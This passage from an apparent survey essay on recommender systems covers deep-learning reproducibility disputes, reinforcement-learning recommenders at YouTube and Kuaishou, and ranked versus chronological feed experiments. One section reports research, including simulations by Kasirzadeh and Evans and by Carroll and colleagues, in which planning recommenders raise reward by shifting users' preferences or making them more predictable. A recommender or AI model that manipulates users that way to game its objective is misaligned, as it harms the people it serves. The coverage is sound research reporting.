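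In A/B tests, PinnerFormer substantially improved retention and engagement compared with Pinterest's previous summary of each user. The older system described a user with a variable number of lists, sometimes more than 20, which ranking models typically had to reduce to a weighted average. The tests are good evidence that the new system worked as a whole, but it changed the architecture, the target and the format together, so the tests don't isolate the value of modeling the order of a user's actions.

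PinnerFormer's training target counts three actions as positive, which are saving a Pin, examining it for over ten seconds, and following its link and staying for over ten seconds. The ten-second rule screens out some accidental and disappointed clicks. The training loss does not include hides, the clearest sign that someone didn't want a Pin, although the ranking models that receive PinnerFormer's output can still use hides.

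### The reproducibility dispute

While companies were reporting gains, a group of academics began to doubt whether the published methods were better than the old ones. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, collected 18 papers from four leading conferences between 2015 and 2018, each proposing a deep learning method for recommending a short list of items. After asking the papers' authors for any missing code or data and waiting 30 days for an answer, they could reproduce seven of the 18.

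They then properly tuned a set of simple methods, mostly neighborhood methods of the kind Amazon was using in 2003, and compared the seven with them. Six of the seven often performed worse than the simple methods. On one dataset, a method with an elaborate memory component put the right item in the top ten 50% of the time, while a list of the most popular items, the same for everyone, did so 66% of the time. The seventh beat all the simple methods by 10% to 20%, but its lead over a well-tuned linear model was at most about 5% and disappeared on some measures.

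Carelessness explains part of this. In two of the papers, the researchers chose when to stop training by looking at the test data, which biases the reported results upward. A third paper reported a huge lead on a film dataset, but its published test set contained far more popular films than a random split would produce. When Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues made their own random split, the method did worse than the popularity list.

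The broader problem was weak baselines, the older methods against which new ones are tested. Researchers tuned their own methods but often left the baselines at default settings, or compared one neural method only with another. *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), a longer study by an overlapping team, reached much the same result, with simple methods outperforming 11 of 12 reproducible neural ones.

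Rendle, Zhang and Koren (2019) showed in *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines* how much bad tuning can affect a method's measured error. They examined five years of published results on a set of 10 million film ratings, where the error appeared to fall steadily with each new method.

| Method | RMSE, in stars |
|---|---|
| Bayesian matrix factorization, as other researchers had reported it | 0.820 |
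| Best new method, 2017 | 0.7634 |
| Bayesian matrix factorization, set up carefully | 0.7633 |
| The same, plus rating times and viewing patterns | 0.749 |

The first and third rows are the same method. Careful setup alone improved accuracy as much as five years of apparent progress had, and additions that researchers had known about since the Netflix Prize improved it even more. Tests of statistical significance did not reveal the problem. One published result for the badly tuned method looked very precise, with a standard deviation of 0.0004, but was off by more than a hundred times that amount. Rendle and colleagues think the Netflix Prize avoided this problem because it rewarded low error however contestants achieved it, so hundreds of people had a reason to tune the old methods too.

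Neural collaborative filtering replaces the multiplication of user and item numbers with a small neural network. A popular argument for it is that a network can learn any function, including multiplication, so it should do at least as well. In a follow-up, *Neural Collaborative Filtering vs. Matrix Factorization Revisited*, Rendle, Krichene and colleagues (2020) tested this argument by rerunning the comparison on the two datasets from the original neural collaborative filtering paper. Each method had to pick out one withheld item from among 100 random ones, and the table shows the share of users for whom that item made the top ten.

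| Method | MovieLens (films) | Pinterest |
|---|---|---|
| Most popular items | 45.4% | 27.4% |
| Neural collaborative filtering | 70.9% | 87.8% |
| Matrix factorization, tuned | 72.9% | 89.0% |

A network that can learn multiplication in principle isn't much help if it must be large and train on a great deal of data to do it well. On both datasets, the two personalized methods also differ far less from each other than either does from the popularity list.

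Rendle and Krichene's team criticized the use of a network for the final matching step, and they acknowledge that this doesn't show deep networks are useless for recommendation. YouTube's 2016 candidate model uses its network before that step and still does the matching by multiplication.

### The reply from industry

Academic datasets usually contain little more than who interacted with what, and by 2019 many of them had only a few hundred thousand ratings, compared with 100 million in the Netflix Prize dataset. YouTube was logging hundreds of billions of user actions a day. A method that has no advantage on academic datasets could well have one on data like YouTube's, and Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues had to exclude any paper that relied solely on a company's private data.

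Steck and colleagues support this reply, although some of their findings favor the critics. When Netflix tried deep learning on viewing histories alone, it saw no significant improvement over well-tuned older methods. The best networks for that task had only one to three hidden layers. Large gains appeared once the engineers added many different kinds of input. Older models can use extra inputs too, but somebody has to work out by hand which combinations matter, while a deep network can learn them. The gains therefore came partly from the network and partly from the new information. Steck and colleagues write that deep learning eventually brought large improvements in live tests as well, but they give no figures.

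Improving engagement in practice took longer than the offline scores suggested. Some deep models that did far better than their predecessors on logged data showed no advantage in an A/B test, and a few did worse than the models they replaced. Steck and colleagues think greater power made this problem more serious because, they write, a deep model "given the wrong problem to solve" will "solve it more accurately". Netflix wants long-term satisfaction but trains its models on short-term signals such as plays, which can diverge from it. A weak model may never fit those signals closely enough for the difference to matter.

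This is the closest that anyone building these systems comes to the strong argument, and both involve optimizing a flawed target more heavily. The outcome at Netflix was different, though, because the powerful models got better at predicting logged behavior but did not increase members' engagement in the failed tests. Netflix could detect the failure because its live metrics were closer to what it wanted than its training target was.

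## Reinforcement learning recommenders from 2018

Reinforcement learning can narrow the gap between short-term training signals and long-term satisfaction, because it credits a recommendation for what happens later as well as for the immediate response.

### Planning past the next video

Take a viewer who has watched guitar lessons all week (the numbers are invented). One more lesson would hold them for 8 minutes, after which they would watch about 6 minutes of other videos and leave, bored. A video on how to build a guitar would hold them for only 5 minutes but lead to about 12 more. A model that predicts the next response ranks the lesson first, by 8 to 5. A planning recommender instead estimates

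value = reward now + γ × expected value afterwards

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, the lesson is worth 8 + 0.9 × 6 = 13.4 and the guitar-building video 5 + 0.9 × 12 = 15.8, so the latter now ranks higher.

In reinforcement learning, the state is the information the system has about the user at that moment, mostly their recent history. An action is the video, or page of videos, that the system shows. The reward is a number it receives afterwards, such as minutes watched. The policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability in a given state, and training adjusts it to increase the discounted sum of rewards.

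One-step prediction misses the guitar-building video because its training never credits a recommendation for changing the viewer's next state. Planning gives that credit for any kind of change, so the sum would be the same if the second video had left the viewer too agitated to stop watching. A longer horizon also changes the objective, so a gain from it doesn't by itself show that a stronger model with the same objective gets viewers to spend more time.

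### Learning from another policy's log

A recommender earns a reward only by showing something to a real person, so it can't train by playing millions of games against itself as a Go program can. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes how YouTube trained its system on logs instead. The system was one of many that picked candidates from millions of videos for a separate ranking model. A recurrent network summarized the viewer's history as the state, and the policy used that state to assign every video a probability, with the same exponential formula as YouTube's 2016 network. A recommendation that nobody clicked had a reward of zero. Other rewards reflected activity such as watch time, and the system added them up over the next 4 to 10 hours.

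REINFORCE, the learning algorithm, goes through the logged recommendations and changes the policy after each one by

step size × total later reward × (the change that makes this recommendation more likely)

Recommendations that came before a lot of viewing therefore become more likely. But earlier policies produced the log, so items they showed often get many updates. Chen and colleagues simulated ten items with rewards from 1 to 10 and an old policy that showed the worst item ten times as often as the best. Without a correction, the new policy ends up showing each item in proportion to its reward multiplied by how often the old policy showed it. It shows the best item only 4.5% of the time and the two middling items 13.6% of the time each.

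The remedy is to multiply each update by an importance weight:

probability under the new policy / probability under the old policy

If the new policy would show a video 2% of the time and the old one showed it 0.5% of the time, each logged example of that video counts four times. In the simulation, this led the learner to the best item. An exact correction would also multiply by the ratios for all later recommendations. Ten ratios of 2 multiply to a weight of 1,024, and a few such examples would outweigh the rest, so YouTube kept only the first ratio and capped it at about 20. This introduced some bias but made training steadier. YouTube also couldn't log the old probabilities, because many recommenders had contributed to the log. Instead, a second output of the network estimated them from the logged choices.

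With this correction alone, the policy puts nearly all its probability on the single best video, even though a page has room for many. If the system draws K times from the policy, a video with probability p appears at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. Training on that chance instead of on p multiplies each update by

K(1 − p)^(K−1)

YouTube used K = 16. A good video with p = 0.001 has only a 1.6% chance of making the page. Its factor is 16 × 0.999^15 ≈ 15.8, so training pushes its probability up almost 16 times as hard as before. At p = 0.3, the video is already 99.7% certain to appear. The factor falls to 16 × 0.7^15 ≈ 0.08, so training barely pushes the video up any further and other good videos can gain probability. The derivation assumes that a viewer interacts with at most one video on the page and that its reward doesn't depend on the others.

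### What each correction gained

Chen and colleagues tested the components one after another.

| Change | Compared with | Time spent watching | Videos viewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some random choice of videos, with the resulting data used in training | Always choosing the most probable videos | +0.07% | not given |
| Importance weight | Weighting by reward only | no significant change | +0.53% |
| Top-K factor | Importance weight without it | +0.85% | −0.16% |

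*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that each launch became the control for the next, so the effects can't be added together. The importance weight nearly tripled the share of candidates picked from outside the old model's top ranks. Chen and colleagues interpret the 0.53% rise in videos viewed as a sign that people were enjoying the service more. By that reasoning, the top-K launch would have slightly reduced enjoyment, because people opened slightly fewer videos afterward, even though they watched for longer.

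The test and control versions used the same reward, so the 0.85% gain came from better optimization of a fixed objective. It is nearly twice the lift from YouTube's eight-expert ranker, though the ranker's test counted only time on recommended videos. None of these tests measures the value of planning, because no version optimized only for the immediate response. The largest gain came from the top-K factor, which accounts for the several slots on a page, and a one-step recommender could do that too. Tuning also mattered, as raising the cap on the importance weight from about 20 to about 150 cut watch time by 0.52%, more than half of what the top-K factor had added.

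According to The New York Times' *The Making of a YouTube Radical* (2019), Minmin Chen, the lead researcher, told a conference that the launch was YouTube's most successful in two years and had raised views across the site by nearly 1%. The newspaper called the system "a kind of long-term addiction machine". A YouTube spokesman confirmed that the company used reinforcement learning but disputed that the launch was its most successful. He said the system was meant to make recommendations more accurate by countering a bias toward popular videos. The importance weight roughly corrects for that bias, but the reward was still hours of accumulated activity. If Chen's ranking was right, even YouTube's most successful launch in two years raised views by less than 1%.

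### A longer horizon on the YouTube homepage

Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, came closer to testing planning itself. Their method, SlateQ, estimates the long-term value of a whole page, or slate. There are far too many possible slates to learn about each one separately: choosing 10 videos from 300 candidates allows more than a quintillion. SlateQ avoids this by assuming that the viewer picks at most one video and that only the picked video affects what happens next. The value of a slate is then

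(chance of picking video 1 × long-term value of video 1) + (chance of picking video 2 × long-term value of video 2) + …

The system now needs one long-term value per video, given the viewer's state. The training target for this value is the time the viewer spent on the video plus the discounted value of the next page. Suppose the viewer spends 5 minutes on the guitar-building video, and the next page has three videos with a 50%, 30% and 20% chance of being picked and long-term values of 10, 20 and 5 minutes. The next page is worth 5 + 6 + 1 = 12 minutes, so with a discount factor of 0.9, the target for the guitar-building video is 5 + 0.9 × 12 = 15.8 minutes. The values on the next page are the network's own current estimates, so it takes many rounds of training for later viewing to be reflected in the values of earlier recommendations.

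In a simulation, a one-step recommender produced 4.5% more engagement per session than random choice, and versions of SlateQ produced 5.8% to 9.7% more. They did so by recommending higher-quality items, which lengthened the simulated sessions.

Ie and colleagues ran a three-week live test on the YouTube homepage. They kept the production model's inputs and network design but replaced the predicted immediate engagement in its score with long-term value. Viewers in the test group spent significantly more time per session, though the paper plots the increase without giving an overall figure. Since the two versions differed mainly in how far ahead they predicted engagement, this is fairly good evidence that planning can raise session time beyond what a strong one-step model achieves. Unlike YouTube's top-K test, which measured the effect of better optimization, this test measured the effect of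 changing the objective.

### Rewarding the return visit

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video service, extended the optimization horizon past the end of the session. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that minimizes the time between a user's last request in one session and the first request in the next. If someone closes the app at 10 p.m. and opens it at 8 a.m., this gap is ten hours.

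The action Kuaishou's policy takes at each request is a set of eight weights, each between 0 and 4. Facebook's staff set such weights by hand. Each video's score is the weighted sum of its predicted responses, and the user sees the six videos with the highest scores.

Return times are difficult to use as a reward because they are known only hours or days later and depend on weekends, news events and how active the person already was. Cai and colleagues therefore divided each return time by its predicted value and trained separate policies for very active and less active users. They also added watch time and interactions to the training signal.

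The live control used a standard search method to set the same weights. After about 100 days, the retention system's gains over the control had settled at 0.45% for app openings, 0.2% for daily users, 0.053% for users returning the next day and 0.063% for users returning after a week. *KuaiFormer* (2024) reports that a transformer for retrieval raised watch time on Kuaishou by 0.13% to 0.41%, in one of the company's most significant retrieval experiments of that year. The measures differ, but the retention system doesn't seem much more effective at increasing use.

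Before the live test, Cai and colleagues tried the method on simulated users built from a public log. In the simulator, it raised next-day return from 58.7% to 61.8%. That relative gain of 5.3% is a hundred times the live lift. Planning over several sessions beat planning over one there, but only by half a percentage point.

Cai and colleagues treat retention as a reflection of satisfaction. Kleinberg and colleagues' model gives this some support, because in it the reflective self decides whether to open the app at all. But people also open apps out of habit, and a reward based on return time can't distinguish habit from satisfaction.

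### Learning to change the user

A planning recommender gets credit for changes in the user's state, including the interests and opinions that affect later rewards. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argued in 2019 that such a system might therefore learn to change people instead of serving them better. He reasoned that recommendations affect what people like and believe, and that some people are more profitable to recommend to because their tastes are stronger, more predictable or easier to supply. A learner that gets credit for later rewards would then favor recommendations that turn users into such people, without anyone intending it.

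*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger et al., 2020) extends the worry to recommenders that don't plan. A system judged on how accurately it predicts clicks can improve its score by predicting better or by making its users more predictable. The second incentive can stay hidden, with no effect on the system's behavior, until a change in the training procedure reveals it. One procedure Krueger and colleagues studied trains a population of models and repeatedly copies the more successful ones. By the same logic, a company that launches whichever version does better in a two-month A/B test is selecting for two-month effects on users, even if every version is optimized only for the next step.

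Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, define the fear precisely. By their definition, a recommender exploits user tampering if it makes a recommendation that the same training would not have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' preferences. They built a small simulation to test whether this would happen. The system makes 30 recommendations in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Each of five simulated users has a starting probability of clicking on each source. For the "strong left" user, these are 40%, 10% and 10%. The crucial assumption is that an article from the opposing side makes users more likely to click on their own side's articles afterwards, up to a limit of 75%.

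Tampering gets more clicks here because it raises the user's later click rate. Thirty left-wing articles would get about 12 clicks from the strong-left user. Suppose instead that the recommender first shows right-wing articles, and each one raises the left-wing click rate by a tenth (an invented figure). Seven of them would get less than one click in total but bring the rate up to the limit. The remaining 23 articles, all left-wing, would then get about 17 clicks, for a total of about 18.

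The trained system found such a strategy for every user except the centrist. With the left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the sequence learning their views and much of the second quarter showing them right-wing articles, which they mostly ignored. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose a learning method that provably finds the best policy in a problem this small. Tampering was therefore the best policy in their simulated world, but a deep network trained on noisy logs might not find it.

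Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, used a richer model of preference change, adapted from economics. Simulated users shift toward preferences they expect future recommendations to satisfy, while giving some weight to their current ones. Users with certain preferences also choose less randomly, so a recommender can engage them more reliably. The table shows how much users valued the items they chose, scored by three different sets of preferences.

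| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Preferences at the start | Preferences they would have had with random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Reinforcement learning with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Planning raised engagement by 31% over the one-step recommender by moving users to tastes they would previously have placed no value on. The one-step system moved them the same way, but less far. The penalty worked, but it reduced the planner's engagement by 30%, to below that of the one-step system, and a company would notice that loss. It is also not obvious which column measures what is good for the user. People sometimes welcome a new taste, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that a system built to keep preferences fixed would be undesirable too.

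Both simulations include, by design, a way for the recommender to raise its reward by changing users. Carroll and colleagues write that they chose their setup so that a planner would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that real settings may differ. In SlateQ's simulation, quality kept people watching, and planning led to better recommendations. A capable planner will use whatever raises later rewards, so the dispute is about what raises them with real people, how strongly, and whether the effect appears soon enough for the planner to learn it during training.

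### Evidence from real users

YouTube's system credits a recommendation only for what happens in the next 4 to 10 hours, so its training offers little reward for shifting anyone's politics over a year. Kuaishou's training rewards habit formation more, because its discount factor is 0.95 per session and a session 45 visits away still counts for about a tenth as much as the present one. Yet the live gain was small, which suggests either that the policy did not learn a strong way to form habits or that such effects are hard to learn from noisy return times.

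None of the published live results from YouTube or Kuaishou compares users' preferences before and after they used the recommender. Carroll and colleagues cite experiments in which changing what people saw affected their moods, beliefs and preferences, which supports the first step of Russell's argument. They also wrote in 2022 that nobody had measured how much manipulative influence recommenders have in practice. A direct test would randomly assign users to a short-horizon or long-horizon recommender for some months, then switch everyone to the same one and compare what the two groups choose.

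The best-known individual case is weak evidence about reinforcement learning. The New York Times examined Caleb Cain's viewing history of more than 12,000 videos. He moved from liberal to far-right views while following YouTube's recommendations, but he had completed that move by the November 2016 election. The reinforcement learning launch probably came later, since Chen was comparing it with launches from the previous two years in February 2019. In 2018 Cain's recommendations began to include left-wing creators, whose arguments gradually won him over. Recommendations may have influenced both changes in his views, but one person's history can't show what he would have watched without them.

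YouTube told the newspaper that in its internal tests, people who watched one extreme video got more moderate recommendations on average, but it declined to share the data. Noahpinion's *The YouTube Nazi Panic was just another moral panic* reviews later research and finds little or no support for the claim that YouTube's algorithm radicalizes people. This counts against a large radicalizing effect. It is weaker evidence about milder changes, such as a growing taste for short videos, which would serve a recommender's objective just as well and which few people would think to study.

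### Reinforcement learning in 2025 and 2026

Companies now use reinforcement learning mainly as a later training stage for generative recommenders such as Kuaishou's OneRec. The model first learns to predict logged behavior. It then produces recommendations, a separate reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) observes that this aligns the generator with the reward model, usually the existing ranker, and doesn't optimize long-term reward. In a model related to OneRec that reasons in words before recommending, the reinforcement learning stage mostly improves prediction of the next interaction. These methods are still called reinforcement learning, as in 2018, but they involve much less planning, which removes much of the incentive that Russell described.

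Matveev and colleagues, most of whom work at the Russian technology company VK, want to bring planning back. They train a music recommender on whole listening sessions, with a reward of 1 for a like and up to 0.1 depending on how much of a track someone hears. They keep several importance ratios, whereas YouTube kept one. On a large public dataset, they estimate that their recommender would earn more reward per session than models trained to predict the next track. They also let it simulate a listener's responses several steps ahead and choose the track with the highest predicted total reward. Spending more computing time on these simulations raised the predicted reward further without retraining. However, a model of the listener both guides those choices and scores them, so some of the improvement may come from errors in that model, and no live test has yet shown whether people would listen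 longer.

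## Ranked feeds compared with chronological feeds, 2016 to 2026

Companies have mostly published gains of less than 1% from stronger models in live tests. Removing ranking has a much larger effect. Facebook users who were given a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first, spent about 20% less time on the app. That figure measures the effect of ranking as a whole, not the gain from a better model.

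Social networks suit this comparison because many began with simpler feeds. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Instagram and Twitter switched to ranking by predicted engagement in 2016, and Reddit did so in 2021. Several platforms have kept some users on chronological feeds as a long-term test.

### Why even a crude ranker gains a lot

In an invented example, the accounts a person follows publish 400 posts between two visits. The person has time to read 60 and would care about 40 of the 400. A chronological feed shows the newest 60, which include about 6 of those 40. A crude ranker that gets 20 of them into the first 60 more than triples the number the person sees. A much better ranker that gets 26 adds only 6 more, and even a perfect one can't show more than 40. Someone who follows 15 accounts and reads every post gains almost nothing from ranking.

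The ceiling of 40 applies only while the feed is limited to followed accounts, and ranked feeds usually include other posts too. Twitter described its ranked timeline as posts from accounts people follow plus recommendations of other content. Millions of outside posts contain many more good matches for a better model to find, so adding them may leave much more room for later gains than reordering posts from followed accounts does.

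Switching to a chronological feed usually removes both the ranking and the posts added from accounts the user doesn't follow. To measure the two effects separately, a company would need two more test groups, one that sees only posts from followed accounts in ranked order and one that sees the larger pool in chronological order. The experiments below don't include these groups.

### Facebook's leaked test of 2018

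*Facebook Removed The News Feed Algorithm In An Experiment* (Kantrowitz, 2021) reported on an internal document from files leaked by former employee Frances Haugen. The account below relies on that document and on other people's summaries of it. In February 2018, a Facebook researcher almost completely turned off ranking for 0.05% of users, or roughly a million people.

Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021) quotes Kantrowitz's report that without the algorithm, engagement dropped significantly and people hid 50% more posts. They saw twice as many posts from public pages they didn't follow, often because a friend had commented on them. They also spent longer scrolling in search of something interesting and saw more advertisements, which increased revenue.

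Cunningham and colleagues cite a leaked Facebook document about what is probably the same test. They report that time spent had fallen 3% after ten days and was still falling when the experiment ended. Techdirt takes the extra scrolling to mean that people spent more time on the site. These accounts could both be accurate if people scrolled for longer but spent less time on everything else, such as reading comments. Either way, people saw more advertisements in the feed they liked less, so a company that judged the change only by the number of advertisements seen would have preferred that feed.

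### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

The best-known public experiment took place during the 2020 US election. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) assigned consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months and compared them with users who kept the default ranking. The data run from September to December, according to Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views*.

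Cunningham and colleagues report that participants' time spent fell by about 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram, averaged over the three months. Guess and colleagues found no significant change in participants' polarization or political knowledge, even though the mix of posts changed a good deal.

Fortune (2023) reports that people with chronological feeds spent more time on TikTok, YouTube and other sites, so some of the lost time went to competitors. This matters because the strong argument is about how much time recommenders take from people's lives, not how services divide it. If a person with a chronological feed spends 12 minutes less on Facebook and 8 minutes more on TikTok, Facebook's ranking had added 12 minutes to their time on Facebook but only 4 to their total.

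The experiment removed ranking from participants' Facebook feeds, while TikTok, YouTube and the other big services kept using recommenders. If all of them had switched at once, people bored with an unranked Facebook would have had fewer ranked alternatives. They might have stayed on Facebook or put their phones away, but we can't tell which from a test on a single app.

The participants were also volunteers, who may not be typical users. In the Facebook experiment, political activity on the site fell by 0.21 standard deviations among the volunteers, but by only 0.12 after an adjustment to make them resemble Facebook's users as a whole. (A standard deviation measures how widely people differ from the average.) The 20% fall in time spent is an average for the volunteers without that adjustment, so the fall might have been smaller for the typical user.

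### Twitter's unranked holdout

When Twitter introduced personalized ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1% of its users on a chronological feed of posts and retweets from accounts they followed. Because this holdout was chosen at random, it avoids the volunteer problem. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, 2021) compared the holdout, which included nearly 2 million daily active accounts, with a sample of 4% of the other users.

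Their subject was political reach. They define the amplification of a set of posts as

(share of ranked users who saw any of the posts / share of chronological users who did) − 1

The study's amplification figure for the Conservatives in Britain was 176%, which means that if 10% of users with chronological feeds came across the party's posts, 27.6% of users with ranked feeds would. Every major party in the study gained reach from ranking. But a politician's posts can reach more people without anyone spending more time on the service.

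The evidence on use of the service itself comes from *Exposure to Marginally Abusive Content on Twitter* (Bandy and Lazovich, 2023), which examined data from November 2021. Users with ranked timelines saw more posts in total than the holdout group, whose timelines were chronological. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the holdout group saw about 38% fewer posts per day.

This is the largest effect in any of these tests, and it appeared more than five years after the holdout began. Any changes people made to adapt to the chronological feed, such as unfollowing accounts that posted too much, evidently didn't close the gap. But the 38% counts posts seen, and such counts can mislead, since people in Facebook's leaked test scrolled more when the feed was worse. The 38% could also miss some of the effect, because an average over the remaining accounts would leave out anyone the chronological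 feed drove off Twitter altogether.

### Switching the ranking on and off at X

Nearly all tests take ranking away from people who are used to it. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) also gave ranking to people who had been using a chronological feed. In the summer of 2023, X let its users choose between a ranked feed, "For you", and a chronological one, "Following". The polling firm YouGov recruited active US users, 76% of whom were on the ranked feed, the default, and 24% on the chronological one. Without X's involvement, Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people.

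A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that some participants would see on each feed. The median post had 933 likes on the ranked feed and 40 on the chronological feed. News organizations made up 27% of posts on the chronological feed but 11% on the ranked one, while entertainment accounts made up 42% and 52%. Much of this difference comes from which accounts appear, so the experiment, like the others, measures the combined effect of ranking and added posts.

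The results for engagement, which here means an index built from survey answers about use of X, were lopsided.

| Switch | Change in the engagement index, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval | Share using X at least as much as before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological to ranked | +0.14 | 0.03 to 0.25 | 82.1%, compared with 76.8% of those who stayed |
| Ranked to chronological | −0.06 | −0.12 to 0.01 | 78.9%, compared with 80.5% of those who stayed |

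If the index follows a bell curve, a rise of 0.14 standard deviations moves a person from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. The fall of 0.06, which was not statistically significant, moves them to about the 48th.

Gauthier and colleagues explain a similar asymmetry in political opinions through the accounts people follow. Switching the ranking on moved opinions in a conservative direction, but switching it off didn't move them back. People new to the ranked feed began to follow accounts it showed them, especially conservative activists, and people who switch the ranking off keep following the accounts they found through it. By the end, the new users' chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological setting throughout.

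The same mechanism could apply to engagement. A person who has used the ranked feed for years has probably followed many accounts they find absorbing, and the chronological feed still shows them those accounts. A test that switches ranking off would then understate how much engagement ranking had added over the years. This would also help explain the large gap in Twitter's holdout, whose members never had a ranked feed and so never found accounts through one.

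The asymmetry in engagement, though, could be due to chance. By a rough calculation from the published intervals, the two effects differ in size by about 0.085 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.13. Users who had chosen the chronological feed were also older than the other group, more often had a college degree and used X more often. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such traits and the political asymmetry remained, but they acknowledge that they couldn't adjust for unmeasured ones, such as a desire for control.

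The engagement figures are self-reported because the researchers had no access to X's logs. People often misjudge how long they spend on an app, and an index in standard deviations can't be converted into minutes. Most participants seem to have stayed on their assigned feed. About 85% reported doing so all or most of the time, and the extension showed that 89% of those who ran it were on the right setting.

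People who moved to the ranked feed used X more than those who stayed on the chronological feed, even though they had previously turned the ranked feed down. They might have discovered that they liked it, or they might have found it harder to stop. The survey found no significant effect on their well-being, but this doesn't show whether they preferred the posts that the ranking selected.

### Friends who keep the ranked feed

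In all of these experiments, nearly everyone a participant knew still had a ranked feed. If ranking shows a joke to many people on Twitter and one of them retweets it, the retweet appears in a friend's chronological feed, and the friend benefits from other people's ranking. Huszár and colleagues expect such spillovers to shrink the measured difference between the groups, so their figures probably understate the effect of personalization.

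Spillovers also run the other way. People who lose interest in their feed may post and comment less, which leaves their friends with less to read. The tests miss this loss because they measured only the people whose feeds changed, as Cunningham and colleagues point out.

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* raises the possibility that users learn to write more of what the ranking rewards, which would then fill chronological feeds as well. The posts in a chronological feed in 2023 came from people who had spent years competing for attention in a ranked system, so the feed did not recreate the Twitter of 2015.

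No company has published an experiment that removed ranking for a whole network. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) uses a model to estimate the effect. In the model, putting everyone on a chronological feed reduced retweets by an average of 1.5 per user, but engagement rose in about a third of the months. The average has the same sign as the results for individual users, but the variation from month to month makes the size of the effect uncertain. A model of retweets also doesn't estimate how much time people would spend reading.

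### What the unranked feed lets in

A feed sorted only by time would bring back the spam, clickbait and other poor posts that a company's ranking pushes down. Most test feeds are not sorted by time alone. Cunningham and colleagues call the 2020 feeds "semi-chronological" and note that such feeds typically keep some quality filters and rules for variety.

The filters that remained were weaker. The share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram in the 2020 experiment, and users in Twitter's holdout saw borderline abusive posts about 8% more often than other users. In the leaked 2018 test, many of the extra posts came from public pages whose reach Facebook normally cuts heavily because users keep complaining about their quality.

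Some of the time that ranking appears to add may therefore come from filtering out junk, which doesn't require a sophisticated model of each person's tastes. It is hard to tell how much. Switching to a chronological feed raised the share of untrustworthy sources in the average Facebook feed from about 2.6% to about 4.5%, which seems too small a change to explain a 20% loss of time by itself. But that category leaves out posts that are merely dull, which may well be the bigger problem. However, the chronological feed also showed Facebook users less uncivil content and fewer slurs.

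A better baseline would keep all the filters and show everyone the remaining posts in the same simple order, as some tests of personalization on media and shopping services have done.

Another approach is to adjust the company's ranking rather than replace it. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested several algorithms that reorder feeds to make them less polarizing. A browser extension checked every minute which site was active, so the results don't depend on people's memories. Taken together, the algorithms reduced active time on Facebook and Reddit but increased it on X. The reductions are what one would expect if Facebook and Reddit had already tuned their rankings to hold attention.

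That result suggests that X's ranking could have gotten more time from its users, and that it didn't either because the model was weak or because the company was aiming at something else. It also counts a little against the idea that more time must come from more potent exploits, since people spent longer on X with a ranking designed to be less divisive. However, one of the algorithms, which favored posts with approval from diverse groups of people, significantly reduced time on X.

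### Comparing the gaps over time

The percentage loss from removing ranking is always smaller than the percentage gain from adding it, because the gain is measured from a lower base. If people spend 100 minutes with ranking and 80 without, removing it reduces their time by 20% and adding it increases their time by 25%. The last column of the table converts each loss into the equivalent gain.

| Test | Time without ranking | Measure | Change without ranking | Implied gain from ranking |
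|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 (leaked) | 10 days | time spent | −3%, still falling | 3% |
| Facebook, 2020 | 3 months | time spent | −20% | 25% |
| Instagram, 2020 | 3 months | time spent | −10% | 11% |
| Twitter, measured in 2021 | over 5 years | posts seen per day | −38% | 61% |

The difference in test length is a simpler explanation than more powerful recommenders for the increase from 3% to 25% between the 2018 and 2020 Facebook rows. Time spent was still falling when the 2018 test ended after ten days, whereas the 2020 figure is an average over three months. The 2020 participants were also volunteers, and the two chronological feeds may have had different filters. The Twitter figure covers a different service and counts posts instead of minutes, so it can't be combined with the Facebook figures to show a trend.

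Twitter kept the same kind of unranked holdout group from 2016 onward, so it could have compared that group's use with use under each year's ranking. If better models kept increasing use, the gap should have widened. But the published figure for use covers only one month. Huszár and colleagues also write that Twitter used differences between the groups to improve its ranking, so the ranked feed was changing throughout.

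Even a widening gap could have had other causes, such as more recommended posts from outside a user's network. To measure the contribution of better models, Twitter would have needed a second holdout that kept the 2016 ranking model but used the same pool of posts and the same objective as everyone else.

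## Generative recommenders and their scaling laws, 2023 to 2026

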